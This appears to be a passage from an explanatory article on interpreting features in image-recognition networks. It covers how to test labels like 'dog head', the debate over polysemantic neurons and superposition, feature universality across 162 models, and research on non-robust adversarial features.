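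Networks with equal prediction scores can also differ in ways the scores don't measure. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models predicted brain activity about equally well but differed when researchers used them to design images meant to set a monkey's neurons to chosen levels of firing. Wang and Ponce likewise recommend that benchmarks such as Brain-Score add tests that change particular parts of an image.

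### Edges and shapes in human vision

The edge-and-shape account still describes V1 and how people usually name objects well. But if it means that each visual area after V1 mainly combines shapes from the previous area into larger ones, it doesn't fit the evidence from V2 and IT. V2 represents texture statistics, IT carries detailed information about texture, and some IT neurons respond to small pieces that many different objects share.

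It would be equally wrong to call these areas texture detectors. *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* (Lieber, 2025) compares the responses of V4 neurons to photographs and to scrambled versions with the same texture statistics. On average, the neurons responded equally strongly to both, but classifiers using their responses were 50 per cent better at telling apart two photographs than two scrambled images. The population therefore carried information about shape that the average strength of the response didn't show.

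Classifiers could distinguish photographs from scrambled images, but had trouble distinguishing lightly scrambled images from fully scrambled ones, so even a small disturbance of the photograph's structure had a large effect on V4. This would not happen if V4 responded only to textures.

So the contrast between texture-based machines and shape-based people is much clearer in their answers than in their internal representations. Both represent texture and shape, and in both, researchers can read out information that has little effect on the final answer. Shape influences people's answers much more than those of a network like ResNet-50, and the recordings from posterior IT suggest that some of this difference develops in about the first tenth of a second after an image appears.

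## Do learned features match the names people give them?

Most names for learned features come from looking at photographs. A researcher collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, sees a dog's head in every one, and names the unit "dog head". But nearly every photograph of a dog's head also shows fur, so a unit that responds only to fur could get the same name. According to Olah and colleagues, people on both sides of the argument struggle to say exactly what they believe because they lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object.

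The two kinds of detector do make different predictions, though, for images in which fur and heads come apart.

### Testing the label "dog head"

Suppose a unit in a late layer responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect heads, meaning eyes, ears and a snout in their usual arrangement. It might detect the same parts in any arrangement, or it might just detect fur. The table shows how the unit should respond in each case.

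| Image | Detects heads | Detects loose parts | Detects fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog's head | strong | strong | strong |
| Fur from the dog's flank | weak | weak | strong |
| Head without fur | strong | strong | weak |
| Furry head with its parts rearranged | weak | strong | strong |
| Back of the head | weak | weak | strong |

Labels usually rest on images like the one in the top row, which can't separate the three explanations.

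The fur images should show the same breed at the same scale and fill the unit's receptive field. For a head without fur, photographs of a hairless breed are better than a clay model, because networks often do badly with unfamiliar materials, and a weak response to clay would be hard to interpret. ImageNet has a class for one such breed, the Mexican hairless. Rearranging the parts of a head creates seams, so researchers should compare the rearranged head with one cut along the same lines and put back together.

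Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. They describe their dog-head unit as "pose-invariant", so it should respond whether the head faces left, right or the camera. Turning the head away from the camera would also test whether the unit responds to fur, because the fur stays in view while the face disappears.

The weights leading into the unit provide separate evidence. A head detector should have positive weights for snouts only where a snout belongs, as in the dog-head circuit of InceptionV1, while a fur detector should have positive weights for fur at most positions. Olah and colleagues point out that reading weights at this depth is much less work than making test images. But the name of the "snout" channel also needs testing, including in the InceptionV1 circuit.

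### Removing the unit

These tests all measure what activates the unit. To find out what the network uses it for, a researcher can set its response to zero and see what changes. If the network uses the unit to recognise heads, accuracy should fall much more for dogs facing the camera than for dogs seen from behind. A fall in accuracy for dogs in general wouldn't show that the unit detects heads, since losing a fur detector would have the same effect.

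Removing a unit can also have little effect even when its label is right, because other units may do the same job. *What One Neuron Knows*, a news summary, describes an experiment on a network that generates pictures. Removing one unit associated with trees reduced the number of trees in the pictures by 53.3 per cent. That is a large effect for a single unit and supports its label, but nearly half of the trees remained.

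A neuron that is easy to name isn't necessarily important. Meta AI (2020) notes that researchers often look for neurons that respond mainly to one kind of image, partly because such neurons are easy to understand. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks, measured the damage, and found that these neurons were no more important than ones that were hard to interpret.

### When is the label justified?

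A real unit may fit none of the columns in the table. It adds up its inputs, so it could respond fully to a furry head and half as strongly to fur alone. How much this matters depends on how common fur without a head is. Suppose the unit responds above some threshold to 90 per cent of the image patches that contain a dog's head and 10 per cent of those with fur but no head. If headless fur is nine times as common as heads, then out of 1,000 such patches, 100 contain a head and 900 contain fur but no head. The unit responds to 90 of each, so half of its responses are to headless fur, even though the two percentages make it seem a good head detector.

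The label "dog head" would be justified if the unit responded strongly to heads from several angles, with or without fur, and weakly to the other images in the table. Those weak responses would also have to be rare enough that heads caused most of the unit's activity in ordinary photographs. If rearranging the parts made little difference, "dog's eyes and snout" would be more accurate. If the unit responded only when fur and a face were both present, the name should mention both.

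Olah and colleagues call a computed picture and a set of photographs together "quite a strong argument" that their unit matches its name. That seems too generous, because they also say that the geometry in the computed picture is impossible, which is what one might expect from a unit that detects loose parts. Their evidence from the weights is better.

### One neuron for cats and cars

Some units seem to need more than one name. The best-known example is 4e:55 (channel 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1), which responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that their computed pictures of what the neuron detects showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

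They therefore called the neuron polysemantic. This label involves a judgement that the things a neuron responds to are unrelated, because a neuron can respond to images that look quite different without being polysemantic. The dog-head unit, for instance, responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right.

Olah and colleagues thought that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading some features over several neurons. In their example, the signal from the car detector in layer 4c seemed to spread over dog detectors in the next layer.

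A small example shows how this could work. Suppose channels A, B and C respond with strength 1 to beagles, pugs and collies respectively. There is no channel left for cars, so a car produces a response of 0.6 in all three. Later channels can still separate cars from dogs by computing

car = max(0, A + B + C − 1)
beagle = max(0, A − B − C).

For a car, the first formula gives 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the second gives 0, because 0.6 − 1.2 is negative. For a beagle, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the three channels have stored four features.

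The arrangement fails when a beagle and a pug appear in the same place. The three responses then add up to 2, and the car channel responds with strength 1 even though there is no car. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare and seldom occur together.

If networks store features this way, naming single channels is often a mistake. Channel A responds to beagles and to cars, so an accurate name would have to list both. This is the main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features.

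But a neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the network has enough neurons for all its features, but the features don't line up with single neurons. Suppose that, before rectification, cats produce the responses (1, 1) in two channels and boats produce (1, −1). There are as many channels as features, and the two patterns don't interfere, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The first channel still responds to both cats and boats.

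### A V shape?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition.

He now interprets 4e:55 as detecting a V shape. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that excite it, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

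Cammarata attributes the earlier mistake to misleading computed pictures. ImageNet contains many animals, so an algorithm that looks for the strongest possible response tends to add whiskers and fur, which researchers then mistake for what the neuron detects. His group adjusted the regularisers to keep the optimisation closer to the way real images activate the network. They looked at what most inhibits the neuron as well as what most excites it.

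The flames and the water are the most persuasive examples, because neither has eyes, fur or shiny metal. A fox's face is weaker evidence, since it resembles a cat's in other ways. The inhibition by round shapes helps to show how the neuron computes its response, but the neuron's output can't indicate that something is round. After rectification, the next layer receives 0 both for a wheel that lowers the sum to −5 and for a blank wall that leaves it at 0.

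People also risk seeing the pattern they expect. Collars, branches, folded paper and open scissors all contain a V, so someone looking for one will find it in many photographs. Anyone who thinks the feature responds to V shapes must also explain the cats' legs, which might form a V when seen from the front but often won't.

A fairer test would start with people who don't know how the neuron responds. They would mark every V in a random set of photographs, and separately mark every cat's face, cat's leg and car front. If the V marks predicted the neuron's responses better, that would favour Cammarata. Images that separate the two readings would help as well:

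- A plain drawn V should excite the neuron on the V reading and do little on the 2020 reading.
- The flat front of a van, or a cat's face with a round outline, should do the opposite.
- An upside-down V would show whether the neuron needs that particular shape or only two slanting lines.

Examining the neuron's weights could also settle this. If the neuron detects a V, cats and cars should excite it through the same inputs, such as lines at two angles. If it detects two unrelated things, the inputs should differ, and removing those for eyes and whiskers should reduce the response to cats but not to cars. Both readings could be partly right, since the neuron could add evidence from slanting lines to evidence from whiskers.

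The choice between the 2020 and 2026 readings matters for the argument about texture. In the 2020 reading, the neuron responds to both local shapes, such as eyes, and textures, such as fur and polished metal, while in the 2026 reading it responds to a shape on almost any surface.

### Cars among the dogs

Cammarata also withdrew the example of the car signal hidden among dog detectors. He says no later neuron uses the combination. In the small example above, this means that A, B and C respond to a car, but no later channel computes anything like A + B + C − 1.

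According to 高, Cammarata's group followed the signal through the network, cut some of the connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Their signal then goes to circuits for both cars and dogs. If this is correct, the neurons were named "dog" only because so many of the symmetrical, front-facing things in ImageNet are dogs. This would be a real example of the problem with the dog-head label, except that the neurons would be detecting pose instead of fur.

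It is hard to prove that no later neurons use a combination, because that use could be spread across many of them. But the 2020 argument requires later neurons to use it, since storing a feature doesn't help a network that never uses it again. Cammarata adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

高 explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its response from one thing to related things. In his example, a neuron might start by responding to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow things, round things, and dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

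This kind of explanation is almost too easy to apply, because a short chain of associations can connect nearly any two things. *Curve Detectors* made a modest judgement of the same sort when it counted weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of detecting curves. That judgement is convincing because the network's weights explain the extension. For rapeseed and broccoli, a researcher could check saved copies of the network from different stages of training to see whether the in-between cases came first. Researchers could also ask people to connect random pairs of concepts. If people found equally good chains for those pairs, the chains for real neurons would be weak evidence for the explanation.

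Even if Cammarata is right and the features are orderly, the names people gave them were wrong. A neuron that people called a cat-and-car neuron would really detect a V, and "dog" neurons would detect objects facing the camera.

### Ninety-nine per cent of a layer

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them become easy to interpret if the network includes ordinary design changes that engineers introduced to help deep layers learn. The size of the network and the training data stay the same. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds.

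In a more extreme test, Cammarata reduced an early layer, mixed3b, from 480 channels to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons remained interpretable and responded to a wider range of patterns. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated features, the ten should have been hard to interpret.

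This is good evidence that a network can respond to a shortage of neurons by merging related features. It is a weaker test of superposition, because superposition works best for rare features. Lines and curves appear in nearly every photograph, often close together, so storing them in superposition would cause constant errors. Shrinking a late layer, which has to represent rarer things such as tractors and trombones, would be a harder test for Cammarata's view.

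The figure of 99 to 100 per cent is also weaker evidence for the names than it might seem, because a neuron can be easy to name and still fail every test in the dog-head table. The last layer feeds the class scores, so training pushes its neurons to respond to some classes and not others. If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show fire engines, people can easily call it a fire engine neuron, whether it responds to the shape of the vehicle, to red paint with chrome, or to ladders.

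The result also seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found no newer network easier to interpret than InceptionV1. But that study used older methods to compute its pictures, sampled units from throughout the networks, and asked participants to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit. Cammarata's group used newer tools to look for a description of each neuron in the last layer. Repeating the 2023 test on the group's networks would show whether its descriptions help people predict responses.

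Cammarata calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several replies, mostly about the general claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Potts's objection also applies to the image results, at least until other researchers repeat them. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

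*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also find that single neurons in language models are largely interpretable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text.

### What 162 networks have in common

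Finding a named feature in many networks would be evidence that it is more than one researcher's way of describing one network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image networks to find features that recur. The networks included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and the comparison used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

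Neurons in different networks don't correspond one to one, so they compared similarities between photographs instead. For each network, they took the responses in the second-to-last layer and computed how similar every pair of photographs was:

S(i, j) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the network's responses to photographs i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two photographs that produce identical responses have a similarity of 1.

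They then looked for 50 dimensions that reproduce these similarities as closely as possible:

S(i, j) ≈ w(i, 1)·w(j, 1) + w(i, 2)·w(j, 2) + … + w(i, 50)·w(j, 50).

Each w is zero or positive and gives a photograph's score on one dimension. If a fox scores 0.8 and a wolf 0.9 on a dimension for animals, that dimension adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to their similarity. It adds nothing to the similarity between the fox and a teapot that scores 0.

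For each pair of networks, an algorithm matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 dimensions of the other. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other networks, corrected for chance. Universality scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from about 0 to 0.54. Even repeated runs on the same network agreed only to about 0.84, so a score of 0.54 is fairly high, but no dimension was the same in every network.

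People looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what each set had in common. They could identify nothing in common for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. For 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they saw a shared kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance. The share of dimensions described by appearance alone, such as colour or texture, was about the same at every level of universality.

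A network's design, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain how universal its dimensions were. But networks with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' IT cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76).

Networks with different designs and training learn some of the same groupings, and people can usually say what those groupings are. These results suggest that the names aren't purely the interpreter's invention. But people can't tell from a shared grouping alone which property of the image produces it. If all 64 photographs show furry animals, people will answer "animals", though the networks may all be responding to fur. In 2020, Olah and colleagues warned that a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another could look like the same feature because their responses are highly correlated.

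An interpreter also can't ignore the dimensions that have no name. Mahner and colleagues measured how much worse their reconstruction of the similarities became without each dimension, and the difference had almost nothing to do with how widely networks shared that dimension. Dimensions found in only one network, most of which people couldn't interpret, mattered about as much as the shared ones. The method may also have made some features look more confusing than they are, because it can't separate features that a network stores in superposition.

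### Patterns people cannot see

Some of what a network uses may not be visible at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain patterns that help to predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. For a task with two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1 and let f(x) be a feature of the image x. The feature is useful if

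E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that, on average, it points towards the correct class. It is useful but not robust if someone can reverse this by changing each image very slightly.

To test whether networks learn from such features, they changed each training image imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, and kept that label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and a person would see only a mislabelled dog. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

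On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the wrong training labels were chosen at random. In a stricter version, every class took the label of the next class on the list, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for real photographs.

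Later work has narrowed the conclusion. In a 2019 response in *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that traces of ordinary, robust features could explain part of the result with random labels, but not the result with shifted labels. In another response, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial changes that fooled a network, but a new network learned nothing useful from them, so some adversarial changes are just errors. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that the faint patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, and argued that the patterns are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to general features of images.

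The finding about the 162 networks doesn't rule out such patterns. Mahner and colleagues asked people what they could see in unaltered photographs, where a faint pattern that usually accompanies dogs would also be present. People would describe the dimension as "dogs", and that would be an accurate description of the photographs even if the networks had responded to the pattern instead.

### What an interpreter may conclude

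If a unit is named "dog head" because the images that excite it most show dogs' heads, another photograph of a dog's head will probably excite it too. That is enough for some purposes, such as searching a collection for similar pictures. But the unit may also respond to images without a dog's head, and it may not respond to some images that contain a dog.

The name also can't show that the network used a dog's head to label the image. Testing that requires removing the unit or changing the image. The name gives little reason to expect the same response to pictures where heads and fur don't appear together, such as sculptures, cartoons or shaved dogs.

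Suppose a network labels a photograph of a white rug "Samoyed", and its "dog head" unit is active. Someone who trusts that name might conclude that the unit responded to face-like folds in the rug, and add photographs of crumpled cloth to the training data. If the unit detects fur, this will do little good, and the network needs photographs of furry things that aren't dogs. Flattening the rug and photographing it again would be a quick way to check whether the unit responds to the folds or the fur.
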